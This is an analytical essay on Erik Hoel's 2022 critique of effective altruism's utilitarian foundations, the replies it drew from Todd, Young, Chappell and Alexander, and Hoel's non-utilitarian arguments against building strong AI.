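# Erik Hoel's "Why I am not an effective altruist" and AI safety

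## What Hoel's 2022 essay argues

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel published the essay *Why I am not an effective altruist* in August 2022 in his online newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others. Hoel likes much of what they do, and he agrees with them about AI safety, the effort to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. But he rejects the moral theory he thinks underlies the movement, utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Many effective altruists came to AI safety by reasoning about total well-being, so the essay raises the question of whether concern about AI requires utilitarianism.

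Hoel describes himself as an essayist and a scientist. He grew up in his mother's bookstore, earned a doctorate in neuroscience at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wrote a novel, and works on theories of consciousness. He has since announced a nonprofit research institute for that work, in *My new org to solve consciousness*. He is not a moral philosopher by training, and he kept most of EA's jargon out of the 2022 essay so that outsiders could follow it.

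Hoel does not distinguish between act and rule utilitarianism. Act utilitarians judge each act by its own consequences, while rule utilitarians follow the rules whose general adoption would have the best consequences, so they can condemn a murder that would do some good. Most of Hoel's cases are about single acts.

### How the movement got to AI

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) after a famine in Bengal. He asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy your clothes, but nearly everyone agrees that you should do it. Singer then argued that distance makes no moral difference, so you have the same duty to save a stranger in Bengal if you can do so with a similar sacrifice.

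Bajekal (2022), in the TIME cover story *Want to Do More Good?*, describes how a group at Oxford put such ideas into practice. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can to persuade people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Two years later MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and in 2012 the Centre for Effective Altruism followed as an umbrella for both. The group cared more about comparing charities than most donors do. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. If that is right, choosing an effective charity matters far more than giving a little extra.

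The habit of comparing ways to do good led many effective altruists to focus on the far future. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, published that summer, makes the case for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Much of the reasoning relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a trillion people might live in the future, an action that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation, more than almost any charity can hope to save today. Longtermists therefore worry about existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and they consider advanced AI one of the most serious. *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism* (Lewis-Kraus, 2022), a New Yorker profile of MacAskill from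 the same month, says in its standfirst that a movement that set out to help the global poor now frets about runaway AI.

By then the movement had money and attention. Bajekal counted more than 7,000 people who had signed the pledge and more than 200 local chapters. EA-aligned foundations gave out over $600 million in 2021, roughly four times as much as five years earlier. Most of the new wealth came from two tech billionaires, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Within four months of its launch, Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had committed more than $130 million, mostly to longtermist causes. The movement had less success in politics. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) recounts how Carrick Flynn, its first candidate for office, lost a primary in Oregon that year after a campaign whose focus many voters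 found far-fetched.

### A prize for criticism

Hoel had long planned to write some version of the essay, but he published it when he did because an EA funder was paying for criticism of EA. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), in *Announcing a contest*, set aside $100,000 from the FTX Future Fund's regranting program, with $20,000 for winners, $5,000 for runners-up and $1,000 for honourable mentions. They offered a further $100,000 for anything likely to change the movement's course. Entries were due by September 1. Hoel disclosed that the same funder had once given him money, and joked about biting the hand that fed him.

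He also complained about the rules, in which the organisers wrote that they would be most interested in arguments recommending "some specific, realistic action or change of belief". Hoel feared that this would draw trivial criticism, since he thought a movement can do almost nothing about a rotten core. The rules were a little more generous than his quotation suggests, because Vaintrob and colleagues add in the next sentence that it is fine just to point out where something is going wrong.

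The judges received 341 submissions and awarded a total of $120,000 to 31 of them, but not to Hoel's. The top prizes went to a detailed audit of the cost-effectiveness model at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, a review of a well-known report on when transformative AI might arrive, and a new framework for population ethics. A broad critique by the physicist Michael Nielsen also won $5,000. But a panelist later speculated that entries that attacked EA's foundations more forcefully tended to contain fewer clear recommendations, which is close to what Hoel had expected.

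### From the pond to the crowded world

The title comes from Bertrand Russell's 1927 lecture "Why I am not a Christian". Russell thought that the word "Christian" should imply some definite beliefs, since people of every faith try to live decently. Hoel likewise thinks that being an effective altruist requires certain beliefs, beyond wanting to do good, and that these beliefs carry a "poison" that comes from utilitarianism.

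Hoel credits the movement's popularity to two thought experiments, Singer's pond and the trolley problem. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can pull a lever to send it down a track where it will kill one. Most students in Hoel's college class said they would pull the lever, but most would not push a heavy man onto the tracks to stop the trolley. Hoel adds a more extreme case in which, as with the lever, one person dies and five live. A surgeon has five patients whose organs are failing, so he hunts the streets at night for a healthy stranger, cuts the stranger's throat and harvests the organs.

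Hoel argues that people accept the sum in one case and are horrified by it in the other because utilitarian reasoning is only locally correct. The lever case leaves almost nothing to weigh except the number of deaths, so counting deaths gives an answer many people accept. If the premises change slightly, or if the same reasoning is applied to every decision, it begins to justify things that almost everyone finds abhorrent. He compares it to Newtonian physics, which works for cannonballs and fails for galaxies and semiconductors. The comparison is incomplete, because physicists know where Newton's equations stop working from having better ones, while Hoel has no successor theory and can mark the boundary only by the reader's revulsion.

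Hoel argues that the reasoning behind the pond example leads to bad conclusions more gradually. If five dollars would do more good in Bengal than at the local opera house, a utilitarian should move the money to Bengal. The same holds for money given to the museum and the homeless shelter, and eventually for every dollar spent in the United States. Hoel calls this "utilitarian arbitrage", after the trader's practice of buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive, and he sees no point at which a utilitarian may stop. Protected land would go next, because hikers' enjoyment of it counts for less than the lives of all the people who could live there in apartment blocks fed by hydroponic farms.

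This reasoning eventually leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons*, named the repugnant conclusion. Suppose ten billion people have lives that each score 100 on some scale of well-being, for a total of a trillion, and a life barely worth living scores 1. A world with two trillion such barely worthwhile lives has twice the total, so anyone who ranks worlds by totals must prefer it. Hoel sees this as one vivid case of a problem that arises everywhere, though he thinks utilitarians comfort themselves by treating it as a puzzle in population ethics that arises only at extremes. He uses "repugnant conclusions", in the plural, for any abhorrent result of utilitarian reasoning, including the surgeon case.

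Hoel moves rather fast here from helping existing people to creating new ones. Sending the opera money to a famine helps people who already exist, but filling the parks with apartment blocks is an improvement only if creating a new life adds to the good in the same way as helping an existing person. Singer's pond argument doesn't include that premise, so someone persuaded by it could still reject the premise. The surgeon example supports Hoel's argument better because everyone in it already exists.

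### Hiccups and sharks

Hoel explains these bad results by saying that goods and evils differ in kind as well as in amount. He quotes a passage, without naming its author, about a choice between sparing a googolplex of people one hiccup each and sparing one person from sharks that would tear them limb from limb. (A googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros, and a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros.) According to the passage, anyone who gives a hiccup any negative value at all must accept that some number of hiccups is worse than the shark attack. The argument relies on aggregation, the idea that enough small harms add up to more than any large one.

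Hoel answers, "No. There isn't." He thinks hiccups are too minor to justify feeding a little girl to sharks, however many there are, and he is confident that a planet-wide vote would go the same way. He would take that vote as evidence that most people never accepted the assumption behind the sum, which is that every good and evil has a place on one scale. Utilitarians tend to treat such a vote as squeamishness. Hoel proposes that goods and evils form what mathematicians call a partially ordered set, in which only some pairs can be ranked. (He calls the single scale he rejects "well-ordered", but the usual term is "totally ordered".) His critics dispute his claim that goods and evils are only partially ordered.

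A trader profits from arbitrage by swapping things that are really the same. Hoel notes that Bankman-Fried began his fortune in 2017 by buying Bitcoin in America and selling it in Japan, where the price was higher, until the gap closed. Bitcoin is the same asset in both countries. If Hoel is right, nothing guarantees that a forest is equal in value to apartment blocks, or a life to a great many hiccups, so a long run of such trades can make the world steadily worse. Hoel subtitled the essay "Morality is not a market" for this reason.

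### Dilute or swallow

In Hoel's view, that leaves effective altruists with two ways to live with the poison. The first is to swallow it. His example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who told readers reluctant to calculate coldly about human lives to "shut up and multiply". Hoel thinks people who reason this way will reach conclusions nobody else can take seriously, and will convince no one.

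Effective altruists can instead dilute utilitarianism by adding limits that do not come from it. Hoel likens these limits to epicycles, the small extra circles that the astronomer Ptolemy added to the planets' orbits so that his Earth-centred model would still match observations. For example, someone who dislikes the crowded world could maximise average happiness instead of the total, but would then have to prefer a single happy person to a whole planet of unhappy ones, which is also absurd. The community could also adopt a standard of never causing harm, but Hoel asks how that can fit with the rest of the view, since for a utilitarian, failing to help also causes harm.

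Hoel sees the same tendency in the movement's everyday advice. It favors becoming a stockbroker over becoming a playwright, even if you would be happier writing plays, because stockbrokers have more to give away. Trolley problems seldom arise in real life, so he argues that a consistent utilitarian must go looking for them, as the surgeon does. In his view, effective altruists need an additional rule to explain why it is wrong for a ruthless executive to make his employees miserable and donate the proceeds, or for anyone to shoot a billionaire to frighten other billionaires into giving.

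Hoel knows that the movement's leaders reject all of this. He doesn't accuse any effective altruist of behaving like the surgeon, and he says the movement has already chosen dilution, which he much prefers. His complaint is about coherence and about what remains of the philosophy after dilution. As the movement adds limits, its goal becomes something like "help humanity", which almost no one can disagree with.

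The complaint also depends on EA being an outgrowth of utilitarianism. Hoel's evidence is mostly about the movement's origins. Singer helped launch it, and MacAskill and others trace their own conversion to Singer's article. Bajekal's interview with MacAskill partly supports Hoel. MacAskill thinks that, according to pure moral philosophy, someone in his position should sacrifice everything he could for the greater good. But he also says he cares about many things in his life for their own sake, without any calculation about the greater good, which Hoel would presumably call an epicycle.

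### The devil's tickets

One of the limits Hoel mocks is a ban on "fanaticism", and he asks where the ban begins and ends. Nick Beckstead had worked on a precise form of that question with the philosopher Teruji Thomas, and Hoel quotes the conclusion of their 2021 draft against the movement. Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation when Hoel wrote, and Hoel says the foundation gave the contest's prize. The published version of the draft, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), begins with you on your deathbed, holding a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with probability 0.999. He then keeps making the same kind of offer.

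| Trades accepted | Years of life on the ticket | Probability that it works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^-21 | about 10^49,978 |

Each trade looks attractive because it offers ten times the life for a tenth of a percent more risk. But after about 700 trades the ticket has only an even chance of working, and after 50,000 you are virtually certain to die that night.

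Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have one of three unwelcome features. Under a timid theory, at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny drop in the chance of getting it. Under a reckless theory, an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough prize is better than any sure thing, however good. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. If a theory is not timid, the devil can always find a prize large enough to make the next small drop in probability worth accepting, so he can lead you down to any probability he likes. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the sure year you started with, which makes the theory reckless.

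People who maximise expected value, without any upper limit on value, end up reckless. In the table, every trade multiplies the expected years by 9.99. Francis shows in *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, that refusing such trades is much harder to defend when each ticket multiplies the number of lives you might save instead of the years you might live. You would be turning down a nearly tenfold gain in expected lives saved to avoid a 0.1 percent risk.

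Hoel presents Beckstead and Thomas's paper as a study of how poorly utilitarianism does in extreme cases, but they show that the trilemma applies to every theory of the value of uncertain prospects. A believer in rights or duties who ranks risky rescues as better or worse therefore faces it too. Hoel's own partial ordering does not seem to avoid it, because Beckstead and Thomas count a theory as timid if the safer ticket is "no worse" than the bigger gamble, which is true when the two cannot be compared. He could reply that a morality that does not start by ranking gambles avoids the trilemma, but he would then need to explain how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The paper better supports his smaller point that leading effective altruists study these problems closely, reach pessimistic conclusions, and carry on.

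### Concessions and advice

Hoel worried that readers would miss his praise under the criticism, so he stressed it. He thinks that effective altruists "add a lot of good to the world" and are right about a number of issues, including AI safety and animal suffering. While attacking Yudkowsky, he says that he was "presciently correct" in warning early about AI. He admires the movement for reading and rewarding online writing, and for paying its critics. He adds that you need not be an effective altruist to agree with them on these issues. He gives no argument for why AI is dangerous, but treats the danger as something a person can recognise while rejecting the movement's moral theory.

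Hoel's constructive suggestion, which the contest asked for, is to keep diluting the movement's utilitarianism until almost none is left. He tells effective altruists to talk about longtermism and to treat it as caring about humanity's future and reducing existential risk, since few people object to that and many moral views support it. In *We owe the future, but why?*, a later piece on MacAskill's book, he explained that he had meant goals as broad and vague as "help humanity survive". He also cited the journalist Matthew Yglesias's point that people need little utilitarian calculation to care about AI safety.

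The rest of the advice is partly a joke, though Hoel insists that following it would do a lot of practical good. He says effective altruists should take rich people's money and spend it on strange, exciting projects, using utilitarian calculations as cover. His examples are cities on Mars, micro-grants, prizes for blogs and his own field, the science of consciousness. He says they should also spend freely on AI safety, even with "no actual idea if it's better than buying mosquito nets". Effective altruists would find this hard to accept, because most of what they set out to do is compare uses of money. A funder who follows the advice still has to divide money between AI safety and nets, and Hoel does not say how.

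## The replies, and how well they answer the essay

Hoel reposted the essay on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and said he did not expect most readers there to agree. Some readers replied that he had misdescribed the movement. Others thought his objections, if sound, would count against every moral theory. He answered several of these readers there and revised some of his answers for the footnotes of *We owe the future, but why?*, his follow-up in The Intrinsic Perspective.

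### Is there a middle position?

One commenter, whom Hoel addresses only as Benjamin, apparently Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, rejected the choice between diluting and swallowing. He described EA as something like "maximising global wellbeing while respecting other values". You can hold that view without believing that only well-being matters or that anyone has a duty to maximise it. As evidence that the view has content, he estimated that at most a couple of percent of American philanthropy goes to evidence-backed global health, and far less than 1 percent to AI safety, pandemic prevention and ending factory farming combined.

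Hoel answered that as EA dilutes its philosophy, it gets closer to just funding "cool stuff no one else is really doing". He also thought the movement's stated values were still fairly utilitarian, since they include comparing many ways of helping, using numbers, and being impartial, which he took to mean adding people up. So in his view, whatever is distinctive about EA comes from utilitarianism.

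Todd replies that philosophers who believe in rights also think it is good to save ten lives with little sacrifice, and better to save a hundred with the same sacrifice. This seems right to methodical readers of either camp.

 Counting people is normal in most moral theories when nobody's rights are at stake. Utilitarians are unusual in thinking that nothing else needs weighing.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, defends a similar position, which he calls "beneficentrism". On this view, promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among the central projects of a person's life. The view is compatible with having other projects and with a ban on harming some people to help others, but it still rules out some choices about where to spend aid. The head of Oxfam GB had said the charity should not work only where schooling is cheap,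 because that would abandon children in places like South Sudan. Chappell replies that if the money could educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan abandons 900 more children. People who run large charities disagree about this, so the diluted philosophy is not something that "almost no one can disagree with".

Chappell shows that someone can accept EA's principles without accepting utilitarianism. He deliberately sets aside the sociological question of how effective altruists actually think, which Hoel cares about. Todd conceded that any way of settling conflicts between well-being and other values will be somewhat arbitrary. Hoel would call that an epicycle, but an arbitrary limit can still constrain people, as speed limits do. Even *Defective Altruism*, a hostile essay that says Hoel "completely devastates" the movement's philosophical underpinnings,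 adds that everyone ends up patching utilitarianism with moral non-negotiables.

### Surgeons and founders

Nathan Young, another commenter, thought Hoel was attacking a straw man. He wrote that a utilitarian surgeon would expect to be arrested, and that it would be foolish to risk prison when donations can save lives cheaply. He added that nobody in EA behaves like the surgeon or tells others to. Young also guessed that at most 5 percent of effective altruists had given up a career like playwriting for one like stockbroking in the previous five years. He asked why Hoel called the movement poisonous if he wanted it to carry on much as before.

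Hoel replied that the risk of arrest is irrelevant, because the murder would still be right under the theory if the surgeon could keep it secret. In a footnote to the follow-up, he addresses a related defence, that no utilitarian would recommend a world with rogue surgeons because it would terrify billions of people. He answers that a good utilitarian should then look for the amount of butchery that falls just short of causing a panic. This is a good answer to act utilitarianism, because most people condemn the surgeon for what he does to his victim, and would do so even if nobody ever found out.

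Another reader cited Yudkowsky's view that people should distrust such calculations because they rarely know enough and power corrupts them. Hoel objected that utilitarians apply this doubt only to conclusions they dislike. They have some reason to be selective, though, because a murder based on a mistaken calculation does far more damage than a donation based on one.

Hoel did worse on Young's claim about how effective altruists behave. He said that moving charity from the United States, where it might save one life, to a poor country, where it might save five, "is exactly this". But the donor kills nobody, and a stranger's claim on your donation is much weaker than his claim not to be killed. The follow-up adds three tweets by self-described effective altruists, one of which suggested bounties for assassinating top AI researchers. Hoel reworded the tweets to protect their writers, so readers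 cannot check them, and three tweets are weak evidence about a movement of thousands.

Hoel answered Young's last question by saying that EA was often good practices chasing bad philosophy, which explains how he can praise the work and attack the theory. His answer does not quite remove an inconsistency that another reader noticed. The essay says that diluted poison is still poison, but then recommends diluting it until everyone can drink.

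A third commenter, who later collected these replies in *My lazy longtermism FAQ*, distinguished two things Hoel might mean by a "utilitarian core". Hoel has a point if he means that utilitarianism motivated many of the movement's founders, but the movement's history cannot show that it is committed to utilitarianism's ugly implications. Non-utilitarian liberals cite John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, and non-utilitarian vegans cite Singer's *Animal Liberation*. The commenter compared Hoel to a pro-life, free-market Buddhist who thinks he cannot be a Republican because Christianity is false.

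In the follow-up Hoel jokes that a true utilitarian is as hard to find as a true Scotsman. He suspects that leaders who disown the label are rejecting only one specific version of the theory. His better evidence comes from MacAskill's new book. MacAskill denies being a utilitarian, but he inclines towards accepting the repugnant conclusion. He also thinks it plausible, though uncertain, that the average wild animal's life is worse than nothing, in which case humanity's expansion has been good from the animals' own perspective. Hoel finds this absurd. He thinks it is good for a polar bear to live as polar bears do, even though it eats seals. (He makes a similar complaint about the book's treatment of AI takeover.)

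These passages are a better answer to the third commenter than the founders' biographies, because they show utilitarian reasoning in what a leader of the movement believes now. They mainly concern longtermism and animals, so a donor who buys mosquito nets can ignore them.

### Does every theory have repugnant results?

Todd and Young both argued that other moral theories also go wrong at the extremes. For example, someone who thinks lying is always wrong must tell an axe murderer where a friend is hiding. Hoel made three replies. First, he was not sure how anyone would prove that every theory has such results. Second, even if they all do, some theories may have more repugnant results than others and reach them more readily. A ban on lying causes trouble when a murderer comes to the door, but a maximiser must always look for the next trade. Third, anyone who thinks all moral theories are equally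 bad might as well be a nihilist. Todd sensibly answered this last point by saying that the difficulty of ethics is a reason to spread your confidence over several theories.

The economist Dean Spears and the philosopher Mark Budolfson had already published a proof of sorts the year before. *Repugnant conclusions* (2021) examines theories that rank populations by the well-being of their members. Philosophers usually compare two populations in isolation, and average utilitarianism then seems to escape Parfit's conclusion. Spears and Budolfson add people whom the choice does not affect, such as the dead or the inhabitants of a distant place. In one of their examples, ten people already have miserable lives, with a well-being of −10, and you can add either ten very good lives or 10,000 lives barely worth living.

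| Lives added to the ten at −10 | Total well-being | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lives at 9 | −10 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 lives at 0.000001 | −99.99 | about −0.01 |

Total utilitarianism favours the ten good lives. Average utilitarianism favours the 10,000 poor ones, because they dilute the misery.

The general theorem uses the same trick. Its main assumption, called Aggregation, is that what happens to a small group makes hardly any difference to the overall evaluation once everyone else is numerous enough. If a huge unaffected population has lives slightly worse than barely worth living, adding some wonderful lives barely changes the evaluation. Adding some terrible lives and an even larger number of barely good ones ranks higher, because the barely good lives dominate. Given modest further assumptions, every theory that satisfies Aggregation therefore sometimes ranks adding terrible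 lives and many barely good ones above adding wonderful lives. A second result, which also counts tiny benefits to existing people, covers theories that don't satisfy Aggregation, including the one that ranks outcomes only by how well off the worst-off person is.

Spears and Budolfson conclude that because every plausible ranking of populations has repugnant implications, a theory should not be rejected for having them. This answers Hoel's doubt about theories that rank populations, but their proof assumes that any two populations can be ranked, which Hoel denies. He could accept the theorem and conclude that ranking populations is the mistake. The theorem also doesn't cover rules such as "do not kill", which don't rank populations.

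It also leaves open his claim about degrees of repugnance. Ajantaival (2022) defends "minimalist" theories, under which good things cannot offset independent bad ones, and argues that they avoid the very repugnant conclusions and have less repugnant implications overall. There is some evidence against Hoel on how readily theories lead to such results. Spears and the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson studied two theories designed to avoid Parfit's conclusion by making extra lives count for less as the population grows. Both theories behave almost like total utilitarianism, given a weak assumption about adding good lives and plausible estimates of how many people have ever lived and will live.

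### Alexander's tower

The blogger Scott Alexander took a different approach in *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*, which quotes the writer Freddie deBoer and does not mention Hoel. DeBoer had complained that EA's correct ideas were obvious and its interesting ones insane. Alexander answers that critics who reject one of the movement's stranger ideas should move down to a more basic one. He says that someone who thinks worrying about predators is mad should oppose factory farming. Someone who finds that silly too should give 10 percent of their income to poor people abroad, or give something to poor people nearby in a systematic way. At the bottom of the tower is Singer's drowning child. Alexander also asks why so few people act on these more basic ideas if they are so obvious.

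That question also counts against Hoel's charge of vapidity, for the same reason Todd's spending figures do. But Alexander grants that if you destroy the foundation, "the whole tower falls", and Hoel claims to be attacking the foundation. Alexander takes the foundation to be the duty to help, which Hoel accepts in the pond case, while Hoel takes it to be utilitarianism, which the lower floors of Alexander's tower do not need. The tower therefore survives Hoel's attack, but only because Alexander did not build it on utilitarianism.

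One line in the post closely fits Hoel's essay. An imaginary critic offers exotic scenarios in which utilitarianism gives the wrong answer, and Alexander asks whether the critic gives a tenth of his income to poor people who are not in those scenarios. This is a fair challenge to the critic's conduct, but it has no bearing on whether utilitarianism is true.

On that question Alexander is closer to Hoel than the post suggests. He reviewed *What We Owe the Future* on August 23, 2022, the day Hoel's follow-up appeared. In the review, he describes an argument for the repugnant conclusion that starts with World A, where five billion people have a happiness level of 100. World B adds five billion more people at 80, which harms nobody. World C has the same ten billion people, all at 95, so it is more equal than World B and has a higher average. Repeating these two steps, adding people and then equalizing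 their happiness, eventually leads to a trillion people at 0.01.

MacAskill and 28 other scholars had signed a statement that implying the repugnant conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Alexander disagrees. If pressed, he would say that creating people with good but below-average lives is neutral or slightly bad. If a philosopher then derived something awful from that, he would switch to other axioms, and if no axioms worked, he would refuse the argument's first step and stay in World A. He admits that this looks anti-intellectual. *My lazy longtermism FAQ* criticises him for moving towards averaging, which has bad implications of its own, when he could decline to follow any theory into its worst cases. Hoel would presumably call this dilution, but Alexander is open about it and remains an effective altruist.

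In the review, Alexander also points out that AI might kill "you and everyone you know" within a few decades, so people can worry about it without caring about the year 30,000. AI is near the top of the tower, but someone like Hoel can accept that floor while rejecting much of what effective altruists have put below it.

### What kind of difference is a difference in kind?

Most of the replies avoid Hoel's most interesting claim, that some goods and evils differ in kind, and he complained about this himself. *The train to crazy town*, a later EA Forum essay, responds to the claim with an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen. The argument applies to any theory that can compare every pair of options and gives some weight to well-being. Suppose option A is better than option B in every other respect, but B's well-being keeps increasing. Either the theory eventually ranks B above A, however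 horrible B is otherwise, or it must give extra well-being less and less weight until it counts for almost nothing. Effective altruists dislike the first result and can hardly accept the second, since they think scale matters.

The essay's suggested solution is to give up comparing everything. On this view, some values are incommensurable, so people have to use judgment when those values conflict, and utilitarianism becomes a model that is useful in some contexts. This is close to Hoel's comparison with Newtonian physics. It also supports his claim that effective altruists have no principled place to stop, though the writer thinks they can accept that.

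But incomparability does not support saving the girl in Hoel's shark case. If a googolplex of hiccups and one shark attack cannot be ranked, then saving her is not better than dropping her. In *Why I am not an effective altruist*, Hoel's imaginary voters call the two harms incomparable but still ask him to save the girl, and so treat the shark attack as worse.

Hoel needs lexical priority, a ranking in which no amount of a lesser harm ever outweighs a graver one. You might rank outcomes by deaths first and compare hiccups only when the deaths are equal. Every pair of outcomes can then be ranked, but no number of hiccups adds up to a death. He says almost exactly this in a footnote to the follow-up, where he holds that a holocaust is worse than a stubbed toe and that no number of stubbed toes adds up to a holocaust.

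A partial order may suit Hoel's example of the forest and the apartment blocks better. If neither the forest nor the apartments are better, you could swap the forest for the apartments and then the apartments for a smaller forest, and end up worse off without making a trade that was clearly bad. Neither structure helps with the surgeon. One death and five deaths are harms of the same kind, so a ranking that puts deaths first still favours killing the one. To condemn the surgeon, Hoel needs a rule about what people may do to each other, like the rules that believers in rights accept.

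Lexical priority faces two standard objections. The first uses a chain of harms. Suppose a hundred small steps lead from being torn apart by sharks down to a hiccup, and at each step the harm gets slightly milder but a thousand times as many people suffer it. Each step looks like a change for the worse. If they all are, then 10^300 hiccups are worse than one shark attack, and 10^300 is tiny next to a googolplex. To block this conclusion, Hoel must say that at some step no number of people suffering the slightly milder harm could outweigh one person suffering the slightly graver one, which is hard to believe when the two harms are nearly the same. He could soften this claim by using his partial order to say that the comparisons become indeterminate somewhere in the middle. Or he could reject the conclusion without saying which step is wrong, as Alexander does with World A.

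The other objection concerns risk, and its example is a hiccup cure that kills one user in ten million. Most people would consider that risk negligible, and they take larger ones when they drive somewhere for a small convenience. But if a billion people took the cure, about 100 would die. If deaths always outrank hiccups, nobody should distribute it, and the same reasoning would forbid much of ordinary life. Anyone who thinks distributing it is acceptable has to accept that enough hiccups can outweigh some deaths.

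Hoel could answer that the users accept the risk for their own benefit, while the girl never agreed to meet the sharks. That seems right, but it again relies on consent and rights more than on any difference between hiccups and deaths. He could also treat a statistical death as different in kind from the death of a particular person. On the forum he suggested something similar about giving, that rescuing the child in the pond may be a duty, while donating enough to save one life in expectation is admirable but much less of a duty. That would be a real disagreement with effective altruists about how to live. It would also weaken the duty to support AI safety, because its funders mostly pay for a lower probability of disaster.

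## Hoel's case against dangerous AI, made without utilitarianism

Hoel opposed advanced AI before he criticised effective altruism, and his reasons do not start from probabilities. On June 30, 2021, he published "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI". The title comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which people had long ago risen up against thinking machines and then banned building more. Hoel wanted a similar ban on strong AI, meaning systems with general abilities like a person's, but would still allow weak AI, which does one kind of task.

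Hoel concluded that the objection to strong AI should be moral rather than based on the risk of extinction. As readers quote him in the comments at The Intrinsic Perspective, he saw "just as much an argument" that AI leads to great hospitals and endless leisure as that robots hunt us to death. Nobody can measure the probabilities, so an enthusiast and a pessimist can get opposite answers from the same expected-value formula. He called strong AI "immoral in and of itself" and asked what anyone would do with it except keep robotic slaves.

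In his subtitle, Hoel proposed banning AI research "by treating it like human-animal hybrids". Most people would object to a laboratory that grew a half-human, half-chimpanzee creature, and they would not wait for an estimate of the medical benefits. Hoel wanted people to react the same way to strong AI.

One reader replied that machines cannot be slaves. Hoel's answer to another reader partly addresses this, since he thought strong AI would raise serious moral problems whether or not it was conscious. If it was conscious, he thought it very unlikely to have the mind of "a warm fuzzy mammal capable of love".

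Hoel wanted companies to show that a planned AI would be specialised, would fail certain general tests and would not be conscious in the way humans are. The science fiction writer Jetse de Vries objected in *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"* that a company can test a system only after building it, and that if the system passes the tests it was meant to fail, someone must decide whether to destroy it. De Vries also thought the benefits of AI were worth a few abominations, since self-driving cars would save 135,000 lives a year if they prevented a tenth of road deaths. But Hoel's proposal would not ban those cars, because a system that only drives is weak AI. The testing problem is more serious, and a rule that demanded specialisation would also forbid the general-purpose language models that companies now sell.

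De Vries doubted that countries such as North Korea would respect a ban. Hoel was more hopeful. He told readers that regulation is feasible because only very large companies could afford to train the biggest models, and that no major state still runs a bioweapons program although many easily could.

### Keeping humanity human

Hoel's *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future* (April 2022) turns the objection into a principle that humanity should remain human. He treats this as an axiom and does not derive it from happiness or survival. He thinks humanness is good in itself, and that this is why *Brave New World* describes a dystopia even though its drugged citizens are happy. He also thinks our ethics gives no guidance about beings very unlike us. For example, murder means little to a digital mind that can copy itself without limit.

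Hoel proposes the "Shakespeare Test" to decide which futures count as human. A future passes if its people would still understand Shakespeare and his plays would still describe something in their lives. Settlers on other planets could pass. Hoel thinks a caste of gene-edited superhumans would fail, as would a single mind formed by linking everyone's brains.

Hoel's two reasons are hard to reconcile. If our ethics cannot be applied to an inhuman civilisation, we cannot say it would be worse than ours, yet he calls such futures horrors. He could answer that we can at least judge the loss. The end of families, lovers and enemies as Shakespeare knew them would be terrible for us, whatever came afterwards. This version of the principle is easier to defend because it requires no theory of value for alien minds.

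Hoel's objection to a future run by AI also depends on consciousness. He uses John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese exchanges Chinese messages by following rulebooks, and so appears to understand them. Hoel thinks AI could likewise be intelligent without any inner experience. In a 2020 survey, fewer than 18 percent of philosophers said the room understands Chinese. Hoel also presents a proof, written with Johannes Kleiner, that no experiment could falsify a theory in which behaviour alone determines whether something is conscious. He argues that if unconscious machines replaced us, they would put out "the light of consciousness", and we would owe them nothing.

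The proof shows that a theory cannot be tested, not that it is false. In a footnote, Hoel also says only that AIs can be Chinese Rooms, and perhaps will be. He presents this as a correction of MacAskill, who wrote that digital sentience "could well be a reality in the future", but both claims can be true.

In the same essay, Hoel finds longtermism, "taken broadly, convincing", because about 100 billion people have ever lived and trillions might live in the next thousand years. Even if you discount those future lives heavily, he says, they outweigh everyone alive. This argument relies on adding people up, which Hoel attacks elsewhere, but his axiom does not depend on such aggregation.

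### MacAskill's open question

Hoel makes his sharpest argument about AI in his August 2022 review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* for The Intrinsic Perspective. MacAskill writes that "from a moral perspective AI takeover looks very different from other extinction risks". If a pandemic killed everyone and no other species replaced us, civilisation would end, but after an AI takeover the AI agents might continue civilisation for billions of years. MacAskill called it an open question how good or bad that civilisation would be, and worried that the AI would lock in bad values.

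Hoel found this a tepid response to the death of the human race. In his view, a utilitarian has to consider whether AIs could make up for the killing by copying themselves until they filled the solar system with pleasure. He thinks a moral theory has gone wrong if its followers must ask this before they can condemn our replacement.

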